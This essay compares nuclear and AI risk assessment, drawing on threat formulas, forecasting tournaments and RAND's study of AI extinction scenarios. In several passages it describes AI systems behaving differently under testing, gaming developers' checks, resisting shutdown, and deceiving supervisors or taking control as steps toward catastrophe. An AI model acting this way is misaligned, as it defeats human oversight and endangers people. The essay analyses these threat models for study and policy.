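A hypothetical group might try to black out a city by breaking into the computers that run its power grid. Analysts put its intent, the chance that it will try this year, at 20 percent. They put its capability, the chance that it could mount a serious attack, at 50 percent, so the threat is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The grid's vulnerability, the chance that its defences would fail against a serious attack, is 30 percent, and a blackout would kill 1,000 people. The risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 30 deaths a year. This is an average, because there is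 a 3 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 97 percent chance of none. If the operator halved the vulnerability, the risk would fall to 15 deaths a year.

If the danger instead comes from an AI system that the operator has put in charge of the grid, intent becomes the chance that, during the year, the system starts doing something that would cause a blackout against the operator's wishes. The system does not need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. It already has the passwords, so its capability is 80 percent. Vulnerability is the chance that the operator's monitoring fails to stop it.

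| Invented case | Intent | Capability | Vulnerability | Deaths in a blackout | Risk (average deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| AI system, lowest estimate of intent | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| AI system, highest estimate of intent | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 24 |
| AI system, middle estimate of intent | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
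| Weaker monitoring, same intent | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| Weaker oversight in training and in use | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 24 |

The lowest and highest estimates for the AI system differ a thousandfold because the analysts disagree about intent, though they agree on everything else. If intent is unknown, the result is unreliable even when the other three estimates are careful. To judge a human group's intent, analysts might have intercepted messages, informers and a record of past attacks. For an AI system, they mostly have its behaviour in tests, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

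The last two rows show a different problem. The formula treats weak oversight as a gap that some existing attacker might exploit. But if AI systems can become threats themselves, weak oversight may help create the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists describes how this could happen. Training rewards a measurable substitute for what the developers want, so a system may learn the wrong goal. If the developers' checks are poor, it may learn to pass them without losing that goal. Then an operator gives it passwords, tools and permission to act. In the example, an analyst who only doubled the vulnerability would expect 4.8 deaths a year. If poor oversight during training had also raised the intent from 1 to 5 percent, the right answer would be 24.

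The formula also fits human attackers poorly, because they adapt. A group that finds one grid well defended may attack another, so the threat to each grid depends partly on its vulnerability. Louis Anthony Cox described such limitations in a 2008 paper, and the Federation of American Scientists therefore treats the formula as a rough guide. The Federation also compares a badly aligned AI system to an insider, someone with a password and detailed knowledge of the organisation. Nuclear specialists already take insiders seriously. The United States vets the people who work with its nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program, though Panda notes that the program has had lapses.

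The operator can also reduce the risk without knowing the AI system's intent. Removing most of the system's access, so that its capability falls from 80 to 8 percent, would cut the risk tenfold whether the probability of intent was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. American military planners also relied on capability when they prepared for war with the Soviet Union. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) reports that they reasoned that since nobody could be certain what the Soviets intended, the United States should plan as if the Soviets meant to use all their weapons.

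Cohn objected that people who ask only what an enemy can do soon assume that the enemy intends to do it. AI researchers could make the same mistake by treating every new model ability as a sign of danger. Even so, Cold War planners did not require proof of hostile intent, so nuclear specialists who reject the risk of losing control of AI only because such proof is missing are applying a stricter standard. A more convincing objection is that Soviet missiles existed, while nobody has shown that any AI system could wipe out humanity.

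### Six disagreements about AI

The Federation of American Scientists identifies six disagreements that make debates about AI confusing. These do not divide nuclear specialists from AI researchers. They divide people who hold three different views of the technology, and each profession can include all three:

- In the mirage view, companies and investors have oversold AI, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and systems that do not work.
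- In the normal technology view, AI is powerful but resembles electricity, which changed society over decades as people reorganised factories around it.
- In the autonomous power view, AI may far surpass human abilities within years and start to act in ways that people cannot control.

The disagreement over the unit of analysis is mostly about words. One person may be talking about a model's test scores, another about a government office that bought a useless system, and a third about machines that do not exist yet. All three could be right, and once they say what they are talking about, they only have to decide which subject matters most.

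The disagreement over safety is also largely verbal. Some people use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, others to mean defeating adversaries, and others to mean keeping a misaligned system under control. If a specialist from each group checked a model that sorts radar signals, the accident specialist would feed it noisy data, the security specialist would ask whether an enemy had tampered with its training data, and the alignment researcher would look for signs that it behaved differently during tests. A sensible inspection could include all three checks, but if there were only enough money for one, the specialists would have to argue about which danger was most likely.

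That argument depends on agency, meaning whether AI systems can be actors in their own right. People can argue endlessly about whether a machine really has intentions, but whether it would resist a shutdown or acquire resources that nobody had given it is a substantive question. In some controlled experiments, models with broad goals have manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the set-ups were artificial and sometimes encouraged the behaviour, and that showing a model can do something does not show that it is likely to do it in ordinary use. *Converging Risks* came out before the break-ins of summer 2026, which make it harder to dismiss such behaviour as confined to the laboratory.

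The disagreement about pace is also real, although careless wording can exaggerate it. Models may improve very quickly while hospitals and armies take years to adopt them, so someone who says AI is moving fast and someone who says it is moving slowly may both be correct. They do disagree if one expects AI far beyond human ability within five years and the other does not expect it for decades, and governments may not find out who is right in time to prepare.

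People also choose different reference classes, meaning the past cases they use to judge what is likely. Those who hold the mirage view compare AI with cryptocurrencies, and those who fear autonomous AI compare it with biological evolution or pandemics. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could spread more gradually, as electricity and aviation did, although nuclear specialists might be expected to compare it with the atomic bomb. The two sides would have to say what each comparison predicts and see which predictions come true, because defining terms will not show which comparison is right.

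The disagreement about evidence may be the hardest to resolve. Some analysts extrapolate from trends in test scores. Others trust records of how AI performs in real workplaces, where a system that did well in tests may prove unreliable. A third group thinks the worst dangers could arrive before anyone has direct evidence of them, so it also relies on thought experiments. All three groups can understand one another and still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts.

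Nuclear strategists have also relied on thought experiments. Cohn describes deterrence theory as the work of mathematicians, economists and a few political scientists, who judged it by its internal logic because questions about its fit with observable reality "were not the issue". A deterrence strategist would therefore be unfair to reject an argument about AI simply because it is theoretical. Reactor engineers and inspectors have a better claim to a stricter standard because they have far more operating experience.

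### What fluency can hide

Interactional expertise lets specialists ask better questions about another field, but Cohn's experience suggests it can also make some questions harder to ask. In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, interviewing students and talking with strategists. She opposed American nuclear policy and wanted to know how likeable, decent people could discuss nuclear war so calmly.

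The language shocked Cohn at first. Strategists spoke of "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities, and of "collateral damage" when they meant dead civilians. She decided to ask her questions in ordinary English, but the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to their vocabulary, they gave her long, detailed answers. She enjoyed using the new words and became less frightened of nuclear war.

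Cohn also found that she could no longer express some of her own concerns. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist rather than an expert. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance between weapons and left out the political and social conditions that peace requires. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

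One calculation helped Cohn understand why. Strategists assumed that an attacker needed two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its underground silo. If every missile carried a single warhead, the attacker would use up two missiles for each one it destroyed. An article that Cohn quotes concluded that the aggressor would end up "worse off than the aggressed". A missile with ten warheads could destroy five enemy missiles, so strategists thought such missiles gave both sides a reason to strike first. The arithmetic is correct, and it can help governments choose less dangerous weapons. But it counts only missiles, so the country counted as better off may have just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions.

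Cohn concluded that learning the language had changed how she thought as well as what she knew. She found herself comparing better and worse nuclear weapons and forgetting to ask whether anyone should have them. Something similar could happen to nuclear and AI specialists who learn each other's language. An AI researcher who learns deterrence theory might start to look for a hostile state behind every danger and overlook accidents. A nuclear specialist who learns the language of alignment might focus on how to control superintelligence and forget to ask whether companies should build it, or whether they can.

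This argument has limits. Cohn was a single observer at one centre, and nobody repeated the experiment with a comparison group. Musgrave points out in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* that her article is almost forty years old. The language also did not completely constrain Cohn's thinking. She went on to write a fierce criticism of it, and she says that being on the inside gave her questions she could not otherwise have had. She also cites interviews by Steven Kull which suggest that some strategists knew their models did not match the real world.

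Cohn also weakens her own case by suspecting that strategic language is mostly a "gloss" that officials use to justify decisions they have made for other reasons. If so, the language may affect nuclear policy less than it affects the people who learn it. Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy and admires Cohn's article, still regards the effect on policy as an open question in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). She adds that every field has its own insider language and that the vast majority of nuclear specialists want to prevent nuclear war. She once saw nuclear policy professionals nearly get into a fistfight over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange, so the vocabulary had not made them forget the victims.

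But Larkin recognises the change that Cohn described. As she became fluent in the jargon, she sometimes felt frustrated with newcomers who recoiled from it and said little in meetings. She now thinks their reaction is probably the normal one, and that they may notice human consequences that experienced specialists have stopped seeing.

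## How far apart are their estimates of the risk?

Two people who both call the risk from AI "high" may mean 2 percent and 80 percent, and they won't know it until they give numbers. The largest collection of such numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran from June to October 2022. Nuclear and AI experts both took part. AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about five times nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear weapons. The tournament provides much less evidence about how each group rates the risk that the other studies.

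### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate on short-term questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

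1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Experts from all the fields worked in teams with one another, superforecasters did the same, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise again.

Participants also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize and a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

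For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions earned higher scores. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for predicting other forecasters' answers rather than the future.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, some three pages long. These set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10 percent of people killed and the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors.

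### What they estimated

The table gives each group's median forecast, meaning that half the group gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Danger by 2100 | Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | AI experts | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |

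The experts as a whole estimated a 6 percent risk of extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters estimated 1 percent. People sometimes quote these totals as the figures for AI alone, as Karger did once in the interview.

Superforecasters rated both dangers, so their figures allow a direct comparison. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts' estimates follow a similar pattern. Nuclear experts rated extinction about one-fifteenth as likely as catastrophe, while AI experts rated it a quarter as likely. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest that nuclear experts expected survivors after almost any nuclear war, and that AI experts were much less sure of survivors after an AI catastrophe.

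Forecasters argued that nuclear extinction would be difficult because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. People who doubted AI extinction similarly argued that an AI system would gain little from using resources to hunt down remote populations. Others replied that it might use engineered diseases, or might make the whole planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

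The nuclear experts' and superforecasters' estimates were much closer for a smaller event, a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030. The superforecasters put the probability at 4 percent and the nuclear experts at 4.5 percent, though only four nuclear experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

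### How did each profession rate the other's danger?

AI researchers may well take nuclear war as seriously as nuclear experts do, but the published figures can't establish this, because the institute's nuclear results pool AI researchers with other non-nuclear experts in a group of 45. That group's median estimate was 8 percent for nuclear catastrophe, the same as the nuclear experts', and 0.19 percent for nuclear extinction, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure.

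There is even less evidence of how nuclear experts estimate AI risk. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, gives medians for AI experts and superforecasters but not for nuclear experts. A separate median for nuclear experts would rest on about 13 people, so recruiting a few different people could have changed it a lot.

Experts and superforecasters agreed on what to fund next, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction differed eightfold. Both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was underfunded at the time.

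### Why did months of argument change so little?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised. This disagreement was not between nuclear and AI specialists, but it still helps rule out some explanations for theirs.

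Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate of the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004 percent, so the experts did not exaggerate every danger. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from but no record of AI catastrophes.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The superforecasters could accept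 much of what AI experts predicted about capabilities and still think that people would probably survive.

The groups disagreed more about what people would do with capable AI, including whether researchers would solve alignment, governments would regulate effectively and people would hand critical systems over to machines. They also disagreed about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

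The superforecasters had not misjudged what the experts believed, either, since reciprocal scoring showed that they predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as other experts did. Reciprocal scoring is a weaker test than the imitation game, because knowing someone's number is much easier than understanding the argument behind it. But a smaller group with strongly opposed views on AI later spent far longer on the subject and also barely converged.

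The participants also had little reason to fear embarrassment, because nothing that happened during the tournament could have shown that an estimate for 2100 was ten times too high or too low.

### Who has been more accurate so far?

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

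| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are now old. These errors count against anyone who felt reassured because they expected AI to develop slowly. They are weaker evidence against the view that people could keep capable AI under control, because none of these tests measured control.

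Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. Specialists may expect too much change in their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

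Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules which assumed that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so a government cannot use the record so far to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

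### How can the same history give answers ten times apart?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, but those in the tournament could not agree on one for nuclear war. Some counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, others treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single event, and still others left out the Second World War because it was so unusual. Some counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war.

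The table applies these choices to the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. The near-miss row uses an invented example of ten incidents, each with a 2 percent chance of ending in a nuclear attack. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one in eight years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| What counts as a past case | Attacks in 77 years | Chance per year | Chance in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
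| Each atomic bombing | 2 | 2.6% | 19% |
| Both bombings as one event | 1 | 1.3% | 10% |
| Only attacks outside a world war | 0 | Up to 3.9% | Up to 27% |
| Near misses | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 0.26% | 2.1% |

Counting each bombing gives a yearly chance ten times as high as counting the near misses, though both calculations use the same 77 years. The row with no attacks uses the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* years, a forecaster can be about 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*, here 3/77. This is only an upper limit, so a record without attacks is compatible with a negligible risk or quite a large one.

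The forecasters' actual estimates for an attack by 2030, 4 and 4.5 percent, fall between these results. Nuclear specialists can argue about a list of real incidents, while people estimating the risk from superintelligence first have to agree on what kind of past event to count.

### What do newer studies add?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied why AI researchers disagree with one another. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. The participants rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

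Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Although 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. Many did not know the ideas behind the warnings. About 63 percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding a shutdown.

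People who were less familiar with ideas such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) tended to be less worried. Of those who knew that concept well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than from rejecting the arguments.

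The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI may read more about it. Safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship, may have produced part of the correlation because they were both well read and worried. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to ignorance. Field also gave participants a short article to read, and it barely changed their opinions.

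Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

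If organisations added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest chance, 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. They judged that pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards would reduce both to about 12 percent.

By contrast, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, about one-sixtieth of the highest Delphi figure. But Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy, while the tournament's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. A newspaper that reported both results as "the chance of an AI catastrophe" could mislead readers into thinking that experts had become sixty times more worried in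 three years.

The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the tournament used medians. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

Neither study can show what nuclear specialists believe or why, because Field recruited people with experience in machine learning, and Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on harms from AI. A deterrence strategist who doubts that AI will cause extinction may never have heard of instrumental convergence, or may know the argument well and reject it. The survey of security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is more relevant, but only some of its respondents specialise in nuclear policy.

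### Are these probabilities useful at all?

Some analysts think it is a mistake to ask for a single probability. RAND's analysts saw little use in such figures when they studied the extinction claim. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes an alternative to P(doom), slang for the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance is the main problem in assessing AI risk.

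In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. A reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars.

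An expert on AI could likewise divide their judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to one. Then:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The tournament's estimates of extinction from AI show why this matters. The division below is invented, because nobody asked the participants how they would divide their judgment, but it produces the probabilities they actually gave.

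| Group | Belief (*C*) | Certainty against (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.262 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 3% |

In this case, the groups agree completely about the evidence that AI will cause extinction. The eightfold gap comes from their disagreement about how much evidence there is against it. More arguments about how AI might kill everyone would not help them much, and they would do better to discuss why the superforecasters are so confident of survival.

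Nuclear and AI specialists could easily misunderstand each other in this way. A reactor engineer who says there is no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity may mean only that Belief is low. An AI researcher may take this as a claim that extinction is implausible and reply that nobody has shown AI to be safe, even though the engineer's statement and the reply could both be true.

Lohn's method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they have no view on the remaining 85 and 80 percent, combining their judgments gives a Belief of 32 percent. If they assign those remainders to there being no catastrophe, the result is 3 or 4.2 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Almost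 any unstudied danger would also have a Plausibility close to one, so that measure would not help a government decide what to study first.

Karger replies to critics of forecasting that people who debate these risks already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction from AI must think the chance is large enough to matter. Once a figure is published, others can explain why they think it is too high or too low. Karger compares this to the regular surveys in which economists ask forecasters about inflation, which show how expectations change.

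But Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of what they know comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20 and 80 percent. When the institute surveyed members of the public, the median estimate for nuclear extinction by 2030 was 1 percent, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. Some respondents may have picked 1 percent because it sounded small.

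The two positions are closer than they first appear. Lohn would still have policymakers ask for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is for the event happening and how strong it is against. Lohn reports that Karger and his co-workers have since said that alternative methods, including this one, deserve more weight. Karger also accepts that officials need to know the reasons behind a forecast. American intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts but made little use of them in their reports, partly because decision-makers wanted an explanation and were not ready to act on a number alone.

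## What did RAND find when it tested the extinction claim?

In a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND analysts Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. The report is the clearest case of security analysts testing the AI researchers' claim in detail. They concluded that it would be very hard for AI to wipe out humanity, but they could not rule it out. Critics replied that the analysts had studied the wrong step, because an AI could take control of humanity first and kill people later.

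RAND (2024) had already assessed the risks from AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the US Department of Homeland Security. In its 2025 study, RAND examined the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction.

### How the test worked

In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the study he led. He considered pandemics and nuclear war more real than "AI doom". His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would disprove this, so they tried to construct one.

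RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

One working scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the failure of three scenarios could not prove it, because an AI might use some other method. The team also doubted that extinction was likely because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any known tool to reach them all. This makes extinction harder by any method, but not impossible.

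The word "conclusively" also sets a high standard. A scenario that might cause extinction would not disprove the hypothesis, so an AI researcher who calls extinction possible and a RAND analyst who finds no conclusive scenario could both be right.

### What the three scenarios showed

The team found the nuclear scenario the most reassuring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause a nuclear attack. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with political messages or false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control through computer networks.

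The RAND team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Scientists dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be, but the nuclear experts in the forecasting tournament also thought extinction far less likely than catastrophe.

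Disease worried the team more. Vermeer starts with a simple calculation. If a disease infects all eight billion people and kills 99.99 percent of them, the survivors number:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population, so even this disease would fall well short of causing extinction. The table extends the calculation.

| Share of people who die | Survivors out of 8 billion |
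|---|---|
| 99% | 80,000,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99994% | 4,800 |

Only the last row has fewer than 5,000 survivors, the tournament's threshold for extinction. But the calculation leaves out how the survivors would live. A city of a million people would have about 100 left, who might struggle to find food or each other.

The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If one person in a thousand lives somewhere it never reaches, eight million people survive even if it kills everyone it infects, so isolation can matter more than the exact death rate. The RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would then have to find and destroy. The team could not determine whether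 this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

The RAND team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but could not see clearly how AI would help bring it about. Producing that much gas without anyone noticing would be very difficult, even over many years.

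The team therefore found a physical means of killing everyone but remained unsure whether an AI could use it. Vermeer and his co-authors also considered combined attacks. A disease would not need to be as lethal to cause extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might come long after the attack.

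### What would an AI need?

The analysts identified four things that an AI would need in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the danger, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover the plan in time;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

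The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need all four to cause human extinction, so the list can serve as a set of warning signs. Governments could track which industrial controls AI systems can reach, for example, and testers could check whether models deceive their supervisors. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The need for an objective is open to challenge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or explicitly intending to harm humanity. It points to misaligned systems, harmful human use, organisational failures and competition to deploy AI, which can make one another worse. But its definition of catastrophe includes irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. A society could collapse by accident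 even if killing the last survivors would take deliberate effort.

An AI might also kill people deliberately as a step towards another goal. For example, it might try to build as much computing power as possible and treat every surviving human community as a threat to that project. An inspector who looked only for an AI that hated humanity would miss this case, but it would still meet RAND's requirement if "objective" includes intermediate goals.

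A more practical obstacle is that an AI would need people to maintain its infrastructure. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the last survivors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists a similar argument from one speaker. The speaker argues that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so an AI that destroyed civilisation would stop running and some humans would remain.

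The argument applies to an AI that attacks before robots can do the maintenance, but a patient AI could wait until they can. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it predicts that robots will bring more benefit than risk in most settings.

### Could an AI take control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that groups who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. Its example was the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

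1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. By contrast, an AI would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It might not need much force, because it could manipulate people through the media or pay them with stolen money.

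The Rotterdam example shows that a population may give in after losing a tiny fraction of its people. But the bombing was only part of what defeated the Netherlands. The German army had invaded four days earlier, the government had left for London, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Germany then needed soldiers and officials to run the occupation, just as an AI would need robots or human collaborators. The Dutch also had a military commander who could surrender for most of the country's forces, but nobody could surrender for the whole world.

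German rule lasted only five years because other countries defeated Germany. That is a reason to doubt that control is always permanent. It would be less reassuring if an AI controlled every country, because nobody outside its control could intervene.

One reader commented that the Observatory's reply "moves the goalpost". RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and the reader wanted a specific strategy that the analysts had missed. Another commenter answered that anyone who controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as past genocides show, and that an AI would be in no hurry. This answer explains how extinction might follow a takeover, but not how the takeover would happen.

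Taking control is different from causing extinction. But if an AI already had lasting control, RAND's requirements for extinction would be easier to meet, as the table shows.

| Requirement | If people can still fight back | If an AI already has lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | The AI needs it before the attack | The AI could develop it later |
| Physical systems | The AI must break in or persuade someone to give it access | The AI already commands many of them |
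| Deception | The AI must hide its plan until people cannot stop it | The AI has much less to hide |
| Running without people | The AI must manage this as soon as society collapses | The AI can make people work until it has replaced them |

RAND's analysts thought that nobody could heat the planet to an uninhabitable temperature by accident, because anyone doing so would have to hide what they were doing. This assumes that other people would stop them if they knew. An AI that people could no longer stop might openly carry on with an industrial project that made the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

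Knowing whether an AI could gain lasting control would therefore bring the two sides closer together. RAND's report did not test this possibility, and the Observatory did not demonstrate it. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations can do little to prove or disprove it.

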